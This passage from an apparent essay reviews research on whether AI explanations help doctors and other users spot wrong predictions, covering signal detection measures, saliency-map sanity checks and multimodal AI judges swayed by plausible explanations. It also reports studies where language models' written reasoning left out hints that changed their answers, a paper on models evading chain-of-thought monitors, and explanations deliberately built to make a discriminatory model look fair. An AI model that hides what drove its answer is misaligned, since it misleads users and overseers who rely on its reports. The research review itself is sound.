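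Users can't see some of the differences between right and wrong predictions. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Claude-4.6's self-explanations were much more faithful when its answer was right, although worked examples in the prompt removed most of the gap. The gap was close to zero for ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1. It was also close to zero for explanation methods applied after the prediction, which the paper counts as an advantage of those methods. Equal faithfulness would not help a user spot errors, and Claude's gap would help only if the user could tell how faithful each explanation was.

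### When a failed check justifies an override

Predictions that fail the weaker check are still right 74% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the doctor should replace the model's prediction with her own judgement only if she is right more than 74% of the time on such cases. If she is right 70% of the time, she would get 161 of the 230 failed cases right, while the model gets 170 right, so overriding the model would mean nine fewer correct decisions. With the sharper check, 290 predictions fail and the model is right on only 170 of them. At the same 70% accuracy, the doctor would get 203 right, 33 more than the model.

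A more accurate model is therefore not always the better one to work with. *Beyond Accuracy*, a signal-detection analysis from 2025, shows that a less accurate AI can leave its user better off if its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. The same holds for explanations in the pneumonia example. A model that was right only 80% of the time but had the sharper check would give the doctor and model together 864 correct decisions per 1,000. The model that is right 85% of the time with the weaker check gives at most 850, which the doctor gets by accepting every prediction regardless of the check.

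The weaker check can still be worth doing if one kind of error is worse than the other, because the same evidence can then change the decision. Suppose the model predicts that a patient does not have pneumonia, the same rates apply to such predictions, and a missed pneumonia is five times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Before the check, the expected harm is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 from withholding antibiotics and 0.85 from giving them, so the doctor withholds them. If the prediction fails the check, the expected harm is 0.26 × 5 = 1.30 from withholding them and 0.74 from giving them, so she gives them.

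### Discriminability and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise, measures discriminability separately from a doctor's general readiness to accept. Let H be the share of right predictions that she accepts and F the share of wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

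c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is 0.84. We assume that the doctor finds each explanation plausible to some degree, and that these degrees of plausibility form two bell curves of equal width, one for right predictions and one for wrong. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The doctor accepts a prediction if the plausibility of its explanation is above some threshold. The decision criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative if she accepts readily and positive if she is reluctant. The doctor who ignored every fifth sepsis alert regardless of the patient had a d′ of zero.

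Suppose the hospital switches to more polished explanations, and the doctor now passes 93% of the explanations for right predictions and 82% of those for wrong ones. She accepts every prediction whose explanation passes.

| Pass rate, right / wrong | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail | d′ | c | Wrong predictions accepted, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.59 | −0.55 | 90 |
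| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 30 |
| 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | −1.20 | 123 |

With the polished explanations, her discriminability barely changes, from 0.59 to 0.56, but she accepts 33 more wrong predictions. Her overall accuracy would not show this, because it can still rise. If she is right on 70% of the cases that fail the check, she makes 851 correct decisions per 1,000 with the polished explanations and 841 with the old ones. Her accuracy improves because she accepts more predictions from a model that is usually right. Accepting all of them would give 850 correct decisions.

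*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two measures to people who received AI advice in ten datasets. It found that they were too poor at telling right advice from wrong to make good use of it, and that this did not clearly change overall when the advice came with explanations.

### A measured case with AI judges

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured a shift in the criterion much like the one in the table, but in AI models rather than people. The judges were multimodal language models, which take images as well as text and which developers increasingly use to grade other models' answers. The results can't show how a doctor would respond to an explanation, but they isolate the explanation's effect well, because a model can grade the same answer with and without it, with no memory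 of the first grading.

Each item in the JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) benchmark consists of an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The images include medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, and also wrote the explanations. The judges saw the image but no answer key, and graded each answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The researchers counted the top two grades as acceptance.

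Only the explanation varied. A judge saw the answer either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a plain justification written afterwards, the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. The plain justifications resemble the convincing but unrelated reasons that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, since GPT-5.4 mini wrote them to support an answer that was already fixed.

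Without an explanation, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. This rate fell by 12.7 percentage points, to 29.7%, with a plain justification, by 13.8 points with the original reasoning, and by 12.5 points with the persuasive arguments. But the judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with a plain justification compared with 23.3% without an explanation. The judges' decision criterion shifted toward acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, and it shifted that way in 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in d′, which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, was between +0.04 and +0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With plain justifications, the 95% interval for this change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction remains possible.

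Most of this was not visible in overall accuracy, which dropped by less than two points. Accuracy even rose for one judge, Gemma 3-27B. With plain justifications, this judge accepted 10 more of the 96 wrong answers but also 13 more of the 84 right ones, so its correct verdicts rose from 95 to 98 out of 180.

Even when a judge had graded a wrong answer definitely incorrect, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was attached. Generic text that described a careful examination of the image, without naming anything in it, reversed only 10% of these rejections. On average, this generic text made judges slightly less inclined to accept an answer, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much less inclined to. The shift toward acceptance therefore seems to depend on reasons that support the particular answer. Across the 41 techniques, there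 was no correlation between how rhetorical the arguments were and how far rejection fell.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from accepting a wrong one. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy questions, most of which the judges could answer themselves, with deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. In a separate test, ten judges rejected more wrong answers when told to work out their own answer before grading, though the increase varied between judges.

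Two judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers with explanations, but its criterion moved by about the same amount with the generic text, so the content of the explanations seems to have mattered little. GPT-5.6 Luna separated right from wrong answers better with explanations (d′ rose by 0.22 to 0.50). Part of that gain also appeared with the generic text, and on a separate set of images Luna, too, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

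AI judges don't always shift toward acceptance. In another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI judges restaurant recommendations along with customer reviews that always exposed any error. More detailed rationales made the judges more likely to reject recommendations, including correct ones. The two experiments differ in several ways, so we can't tell from them why the direction changed, but a hospital should not assume that a longer explanation will always make its user more accepting.

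### What an explanation is worth to an ideal reasoner

The pass rates describe how one doctor uses explanations, and a better-informed doctor might use the same explanations differently. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much anyone could gain from an explanation. They define a decision by its possible actions, an unknown true state, such as whether the patient is ill, and a score for each combination of action and state. An ideal reasoner knows exactly how often each combination of information and true state occurs. She uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each state given the information she sees, then chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let R(V) be her average score when she sees information V.

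Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The theoretic value is R(inputs) − R(nothing), where the inputs are everything known about the case and "nothing" means that she knows only how common each state is. This is the most that better use of the case information could add.
- The human-complementary value is R(inputs) − R(human decisions). Here the ideal reasoner sees only what people decided without the explanation and makes the best use of those decisions. The difference is the useful information that people have not yet exploited.
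- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average score when they get the explanation, ideally measured by giving it to a random half of them.

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation method, because it depends only on the decision and the information about the case. If it is close to zero, researchers need not test any explanation for that decision. In the pneumonia example, the value of the weaker check depended on how errors were scored. When both kinds of error were equally bad, the check had no value, because the doctor's best choice was to follow the model whether the heatmap passed or failed. When a missed pneumonia was five times as bad, the same check reduced the total penalty for 1,000 reassuring predictions from 750 to 620.

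Guo and colleagues then prove that for the ideal reasoner an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing:

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If a person can produce signal B from signal A without learning anything more about the true state, then A allows decisions at least as good as B does. Someone who has the inputs and the prediction can compute the explanation from them, so also being given the explanation can't improve the best decisions they could make. It can't make those decisions worse either, because the person can ignore the explanation, so the two scores must be equal.

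For the simple sepsis model, an ideal reasoner who knows that the lactate is 4.0, the age 78 and the score 0.50 could work out the contributions of 0.25 and 0.15 herself, so seeing them on a panel would not change her estimate. This is true even if she has information the model lacks, such as a nurse's worry, because she would combine it directly with the inputs. By the same argument, even the prediction adds nothing if she has every input the model used.

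Guo and colleagues illustrate the framework with hospital records and chest X-rays, which are used to decide whether to perform an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Access to the case information would raise an ideal reasoner's score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of her score without it. The researchers estimated this after grouping similar cases, since an X-ray that occurs only once would otherwise seem to predict its outcome perfectly. They then compared feature attributions from LIME and SHAP with examples of similar patients who had the same or a different prediction. On their own, the examples were more informative than the attributions, but every type of explanation was much less informative than the full case information.

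The "human" decisions in this example came from a rule-based program that the researchers applied to radiology reports, not from doctors, and thresholds on blood tests stood in for the diagnosis of heart disease. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the simulated decisions captured very little of the available information. The explanations added little to those decisions. The example therefore shows how to do the calculation, but it is poor evidence of what explanations would add to a practising cardiologist's judgement.

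### Why an explanation can still help a doctor

Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers explanations to people assumes those people are not fully rational. That is too strong, because the ideal reasoner in their proof also knows how the inputs, predictions and true outcomes are related, and so knows how reliable the model is for every kind of patient. A doctor can be fully rational without knowing any of this.

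Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that her hospital installed either of two versions of the sepsis model, both of which would raise an alert for this patient. One relies on lactate and age, and its alerts for patients like him are right 90% of the time. The other relies on the hour of the blood test, which stopped being informative when the ward moved its routine tests to 3 a.m., and its alerts are right 50% of the time. If she sees only the inputs and the alert, her confidence should be 70%. A faithful explanation panel would show her which version she has, and her confidence should then become 90% or 50%. Even a perfectly rational doctor would learn this from the panel, because she could not have computed it without knowing which version was running. Once she knows the version, she learns nothing new about it from the next patient's panel, and the proof applies again.

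A doctor can learn from similar past cases in the same way. An ideal reasoner already knows how often patients like this one turn out to be septic, but a doctor may first learn it from seeing several close matches and their outcomes. The proof also assumes that the reasoner has seen all the inputs. A doctor who has not read the whole record may learn from the panel that the lactate is 4.0 or that someone ordered the test at 3 a.m.

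Guo and colleagues describe how explanations could help people with limited time and attention. Some users miss useful information in a case, and an explanation may make it easier to extract. The Danish psychologists who had missed an applicant's answer about a phobia were in this position. Other users have accurate beliefs but do not always choose the best action. They could use an explanation to estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, for example through a plausibility check that compares the importance of each factor with their own understanding of the problem. A user who knows nothing about how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth has no basis for this comparison and would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

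People's decisions can also improve for reasons unrelated to what the explanation contains. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with heatmaps of the important words, and by about seven with heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting has no information about whether a review is fake, but it may have made people more willing to follow the model. Berger and colleagues report that the model was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. Greater willingness to follow the model would be a change in the criterion, and it would make decisions worse wherever the model was less accurate than its users.

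Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok and Weld, who argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the user verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without revealing the true state, for instance by indicating that the model is unreliable and so prompting people to use their own knowledge. The sepsis panel that listed the hour of the test supports this reply, since it gave the doctor a useful question to ask without verifying sepsis. But the nurse's answer to that question was the kind of evidence that Fok and Weld require.

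## Explanations that misreport the model

The sepsis panel that listed the hour of the blood test helped the doctor ask a useful question because the model did use the hour. Suppose instead that the panel lists lactate and age regardless of which version of the model the hospital has installed. The doctor finds both reasons sensible and accepts the alert. Her judgment applies only to a model that relies on lactate and age, but the hospital may be running the version that uses the hour.

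She thought the two versions equally likely, with alerts right 90% and 50% of the time, so her confidence in an alert started at 70%. A faithful panel listing lactate and age would raise it to 90%, but a panel that lists them whichever version she has should leave it at 70%. If the panel omits the hour in 40% of the cases where the model used it, and lists lactate and age instead, the chance that she has the better version is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. Her confidence should then be 0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.50, or 79%, so she is 11 points too confident if she assumes the panel is faithful. A panel can also list a factor that the model ignored, which may lead her to reject a sound prediction.

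Researchers usually have no known correct explanation of a neural network's prediction to compare against. They therefore test an explanation by changing something whose effect they know, such as the model's weights or a mark on the image, and checking whether the explanation changes as it should.

### Heatmaps from a model with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random numbers. They did this layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the heatmaps as they went. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a heatmap that is supposed to show why the trained network identified one should look very different after the weights are replaced.

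A method called Guided Backprop failed the test because its heatmap barely changed. It passes the score backwards through the network and sets negative values to zero along the way. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with a coarser method called Grad-CAM, also failed. Grad-CAM alone passed, as did plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

With two other methods, the signs in the maps, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, soon bore no relation to the original ones. But the bird's outline stayed visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture itself shows through. Someone looking only at which areas are bright would not notice that the model had stopped working.

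In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorised the wrong labels and could only guess on new images, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The medical equivalent would be a heatmap that traces the shadow in a lung just as neatly when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines without using any model.

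*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the 2018 test depend on the images used. If a photograph shows only a bird, there is little else to highlight, so a working model and a broken one may produce similar maps. The paper's version of the test used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct answer. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed. Failing the 2018 test therefore doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model, and a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own model and images.

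### Where heatmaps point on a chest X-ray

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied such tests to eight heatmap methods, using one set of chest X-rays for pneumonia and another for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The tests checked whether each method found the abnormality, whether its maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and whether it gave similar maps for separately trained networks of the same design and of different designs. Every method failed at least one test.

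The researchers measured how well the heatmaps located pneumonia by comparing them with boxes that experts had drawn around it. The best method, XRAI, scored 0.52 out of a possible 1, and a network trained specifically to locate pneumonia scored 0.60. A map made by averaging the boxes from other patients' X-rays, without using the patient's own X-ray, scored 0.47, better than seven of the eight methods. For two methods, heatmaps from a network with random weights located pneumonia better than heatmaps from the trained network.

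XRAI's heatmaps marked the right place most often, but XRAI failed the random-weights test on both sets of X-rays. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy would have chosen a method that responded too little to what the model had learned. Guided Backprop passed, although it had failed in 2018. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its maps before and after randomisation differed at least as much as maps of two different patients, so whether a method passes depends on the threshold researchers set as well as on the images.

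Heatmaps also changed when the researchers trained the same kind of network twice. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two networks' maps of the pneumothorax images had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the heatmap method. A doctor could see the bright area move after a routine retraining even if the prediction stayed the same. Both maps could still be faithful, since the two networks may use different parts of the image.

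Radiologists outline the same abnormality slightly differently. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) therefore had one group of radiologists draw reference outlines for ten findings, then compared a second group and seven heatmap methods with those outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but on average its overlap with the reference was 27% worse than the second group's, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. Results varied by finding, with Grad-CAM's overlap 76% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but better than theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung.

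Saporta and colleagues made this comparison only on X-rays where the model had correctly detected the finding. The model was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Yet the heatmap's brightest point lay on a device in only 36% of the X-rays where the model had correctly detected one. A doctor who rejected the prediction whenever the brightest point missed the device would reject nearly two thirds of these correct predictions.

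The researchers could not tell whether the model or the heatmap method was to blame. A model might infer from other signs of intensive care that a tube is present, and a heatmap that missed the tube would then be faithful to the model. Either way, the doctor can't assume that the bright area is where the model found the abnormality. Grad-CAM did locate findings better when the model was more confident, so a well-placed heatmap may indicate a reliable prediction, but the software could show her the confidence score directly. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley quotes the study's conclusion that heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

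### Cues that the user does not suspect

A spurious cue is a feature that helps a model predict the labels in its training data but has no real connection with the task. For example, one model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues to test whether explanations would reveal them.

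One experiment used X-rays of children's hands, from which a model estimates bone age. The researchers stamped a hospital's initials on the training images of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the stamp, they added it to images that the model had placed in other age groups, and counted the model as faulty only if more than 85% of those images moved into the pre-puberty group. They used a sound model, trained without this shortcut, for comparison.

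| Model | X-ray | Heatmap | What a doctor might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the stamp | Stamped | Highlights the stamp | The model is faulty (correct) |
| Relies on the stamp | Not stamped | Has no stamp to highlight | The model is sound (wrong) |
| Ignores the stamp | Stamped | Often highlights the stamp anyway | The model is faulty (wrong) |

For unstamped images, the researchers compared the faulty model's heatmaps with the sound model's. With three of the four methods, the two were only weakly similar, so the fault did affect the heatmaps. But a doctor would have no sound model to compare against, and nothing in the faulty model's heatmap would make her think of a stamp. When the planted cue was a slight blur in the background, the heatmaps didn't reliably reveal it even on images with the blur.

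The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate whether they would recommend models that identify dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about spurious cues, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only people given a concept-based method rejected it, with a median rating of 2. This method measures how strongly a feature named in advance affects the prediction, so it helps only if someone already suspects the right feature.

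*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation, and finds that explanations often contain information about a model's reliance on an unknown cue, but that people usually can't see it. A developer could write software to extract this information from many explanations, but a doctor could not see it in a single heatmap.

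### When two methods disagree

Different explanation methods can give different explanations for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with feature attributions, and 21 had run into such disagreements. Nearly all of them thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which factors ranked highest, their order, and the direction of each factor's effect.

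Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores. Suppose that two methods explain why a model rated a loan applicant as high-risk:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past bankruptcy, raises risk | Debt, raises risk |
| 2 | Debt, raises risk | Past bankruptcy, lowers risk |
| 3 | Salary, lowers risk | Postcode, raises risk |

The lists share two of their three factors, so feature agreement is 2/3. No factor has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 0. Only debt appears in both with the same direction, so sign agreement is 1/3. One of the data scientists had seen a similar case and thought the refusal could be trusted only if bankruptcy counted towards it, not against it. The result of that plausibility check depends here on which explanation method the lender uses.

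The researchers then compared six explanation methods on real data. One model classified 4,937 criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven factors. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these factors in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. But on photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely.

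Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are accurate. For example, a model's predicted sepsis risk might rise with lactate up to 3.5 and then level off. For a patient at 4.0, a method that measures sensitivity to small changes gives lactate a value of zero, because a slightly different lactate level would not change the score. SHAP gives lactate a large share, because the score falls when lactate is unknown. The methods measure different things, but a panel may label both results "importance".

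Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with them and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Clinicians may be less troubled. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them alerts from a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Two explanation methods each listed three reasons for the same alert. For one patient, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the second method did not list it.

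The clinicians mostly didn't mind, provided the alert was accurate. One senior doctor pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. A senior nurse said she would take the alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to find out what was wrong. A wrong reason does limited harm if the alert only prompts someone to examine the patient. It matters more when staff use the reasons to decide whether to examine the patient.

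For the interviews, the researchers chose only cases in which the alert was correct, but clinicians on a ward don't know in advance which alerts are correct. Another senior doctor preferred one of the two methods because it fitted their existing beliefs about the patient. A clinician who settles disagreements between methods this way will tend to choose the explanation that confirms their view, even when that view is wrong.

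Developers could try to prevent explanation methods from disagreeing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model that lets developers control how much the methods agree. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both leave out the hour of the blood test.

### A limit on what attributions can show

Users also cannot answer some questions about a model with certain attribution methods, even when the methods work as designed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average, as lactate and age did when they added up to 0.40. It is linear if adding two models together also adds their contributions. The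 proof also assumes that the model could be any member of a flexible family, such as neural networks, and that the user has only the attributions as evidence.

In an invented example, a model with lactate as its only input predicts a risk of 0.50 for a patient whose lactate is 4.0. The average risk is 0.10, so by completeness lactate's contribution must be +0.40. This holds whether risk keeps rising above 4.0 or peaks there and then falls, as long as the average risk is the same. A doctor therefore can't tell from the contribution whether a higher lactate would raise the score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. For questions like this one, no rule for interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

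The theorem concerns what is guaranteed for every model in the family, so it does not show that attributions usually mislead on the models hospitals use, many of which may respond smoothly to lactate. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then rerunning the model. For example, if the software lets the doctor enter a lactate of 4.5, she can see what happens to the score.

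Explanations can also mislead by design. Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations make it look fair. A borrower or loan officer who sees an innocuous list of reasons therefore can't rule out discrimination. Comparing the model's decisions across groups of applicants would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the explanation.

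### What language models leave out

A model's written explanation of its own answer can also be wrong about how the model reached that answer. To test for this, researchers add to the prompt a cue that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention cues that influence their answers. In one version, the researchers rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often switched to the answer the cue favoured, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that matched the cue, and only one mentioned it. The rest gave reasons related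 to the question.

Both models are long obsolete, and newer ones often work through a problem at length in a written reasoning trace before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models by putting hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of a complete account.

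A doctor might meet this problem when a colleague's referral letter begins with a guess that the patient has a clot in the lung. She gives the letter and the patient's record to a language model, which answers that it is a clot and cites the fast pulse and low oxygen without mentioning the guess. The model may only be repeating the guess, even though its answer looks like an independent opinion. The doctor can still use the pulse and oxygen level, which are in the record and are real evidence for a clot, but she shouldn't count the model's agreement with her colleague as further evidence.

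The exact rates don't carry over to today's models, but in 2026 Herrewijnen and colleagues still question whether self-explanations are faithful, partly because a language model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to a record of how it reached that answer. They add that asking for an explanation can itself change the model's answer.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that traces may be more reliable when a model needs them to reach the answer. A model can copy a simple hint without mentioning it, but if using the hint takes several steps of reasoning, those steps tend to appear in the trace. By this argument, a doctor has more reason to believe that a written dose calculation produced the dose than that a list of symptoms produced a diagnosis. She can also check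 the dose by redoing the calculation.

### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that common tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that don't hold for language models. Many of these tests remove the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes.

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so comparing one run with a hint to one without it shows little. Running each version many times largely solves this. Suppose a model picks a certain answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 with it. If the hint never drives the model away from that answer, about 50 of those 70 answers depend on it. If only 10 of the 70 explanations mention the hint, at least about 40 leave out what changed the answer.

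Even removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a test that deletes a word may measure the model's sensitivity to any edit instead of the word's importance. Researchers can check for this by making equally large edits that shouldn't matter, such as adding a neutral sentence where a test would add a hint.

The objection to deletion is harder to answer. A model may still call a film review positive after researchers have removed every positive word, because it falls back on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this could count against the explanation, since the model did not need the cited words. But the model may have had more than one sufficient reason for its prediction. If a high lactate and a positive blood culture would each have led a model to predict sepsis, removing either one does not change the prediction, even though an explanation that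 cites both is accurate.

These objections weaken deletion tests more than hint tests, in which researchers rerun a case with an added hint and so know what changed the answer. Hint tests show that a rationale can leave out a decisive cue, but their cues are artificial, so they can't show how often this happens with an ordinary patient record.

### Explanation or performance testing?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanations can't justify an individual clinical decision. When an explanation highlights an area, users still have to guess what the model found there, and no explanation is guaranteed to be accurate for a particular patient. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi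 and her colleagues would likewise have hospitals rely on thorough testing of a model's performance, including on patients unlike those it was trained on. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults across many cases.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Rudin concludes that developers should build models people can read directly. She argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because then it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need both. An explanation that is faithful 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user doesn't know which one. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features.

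The simple sepsis model illustrates her point, because a table of its four risks is easier to understand than the attribution panel and shows the joint effect that the panel doesn't show. But reading the model correctly doesn't make its alerts more accurate.

Readable models are harder to build for images. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray model that analyses the image in patches and is designed to be self-explaining. Its developers test its maps against the same kind of expert outlines that Saporta and colleagues used. This design can make clear which patches contributed to the score, but not what the model detected in them.

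Afroogh, Ahmed and many colleagues, including Ghassemi, renewed the case for testing in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). They want qualified experts to certify AI systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Like Rudin, they hold that if an explanation were completely faithful, the model would no longer be a black box. So any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

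Users need less from an explanation than this argument requires. A panel can correctly show that the hour of the test raised the score by 0.20 without reproducing the rest of the model, and that fact alone was enough for the doctor to go to the nurse. The point about unknown faithfulness is stronger, because the doctor can't tell from the panel alone whether the hour affected the score or the method wrongly flagged it, as the heatmaps did with the hospital stamp.

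Defenders of explanations point to the limits of testing. A test may show that a model is right 85% of the time, but it doesn't tell the doctor whether her patient is among the other 15%. Test results also go out of date, as they did when the ward moved its blood tests to 3 a.m. Even an approximate explanation may reveal a problem hidden by the model's average accuracy, and the user can combine it with knowledge the model lacks. The Danish psychologists, for example, could confirm the answer they had missed without knowing whether the explanation that pointed to it was faithful to the model.

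Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, defend research into how models work but agree that too little of it has had practical effect. They propose judging such research by whether it leads people to make useful decisions they would not otherwise have made. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of active pixels doesn't show. They admit that successful cases are still a small fraction of the literature. Their standard is close to Guo and colleagues' behavioural value.

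A hospital can therefore test both camps' claims on one set of X-rays with known diagnoses. It can measure how often the model is right, as Ghassemi and her co-authors want, and how often doctors pass the explanations for right predictions and for wrong ones. If the two pass rates are about equal, the explanations don't help doctors spot errors, and the hospital has to rely on performance testing. If the rates differ, a passed check is some evidence about whether the prediction is right, even if no one has yet shown that the heatmaps are faithful to the model.

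Faithfulness still affects how long that result will last. Heatmaps might look tidier when the model is right only because sharp images are easier to outline and to diagnose. The check would then stop working if the hospital bought a scanner that made every image sharp, because the heatmaps would look tidy even when the model was wrong.

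## Explanations that persuade even when the prediction is wrong

Suppose the hospital replaces the sepsis panel with a paragraph from a language model. For the man who had a seizure before his blood test, the doctor reads that a lactate of 4.0 can mean his tissues are short of oxygen, that older patients with sepsis often have no fever, and that early antibiotics save lives. This is more convincing than "lactate +0.25, age +0.15" but contains no more information about him. The software could print the same paragraph for almost any older patient with a high lactate, whether or not they had sepsis.

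A colleague's fluency, detail, expert tone and precise figures are some evidence that she is right, because most people struggle to explain in detail something they don't understand. A language model can write such an explanation for almost any answer. Its explanations can therefore make users more likely to accept predictions without making them better at telling which are right, as happened with Cai and colleagues' AI judges.

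Concern about explanations that persuade without informing is older than these models. Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who tried a prototype nutrition recommender expressed similar trust in it whether its explanations had real content or only looked like explanations. The study was small and measured trust rather than reliance.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

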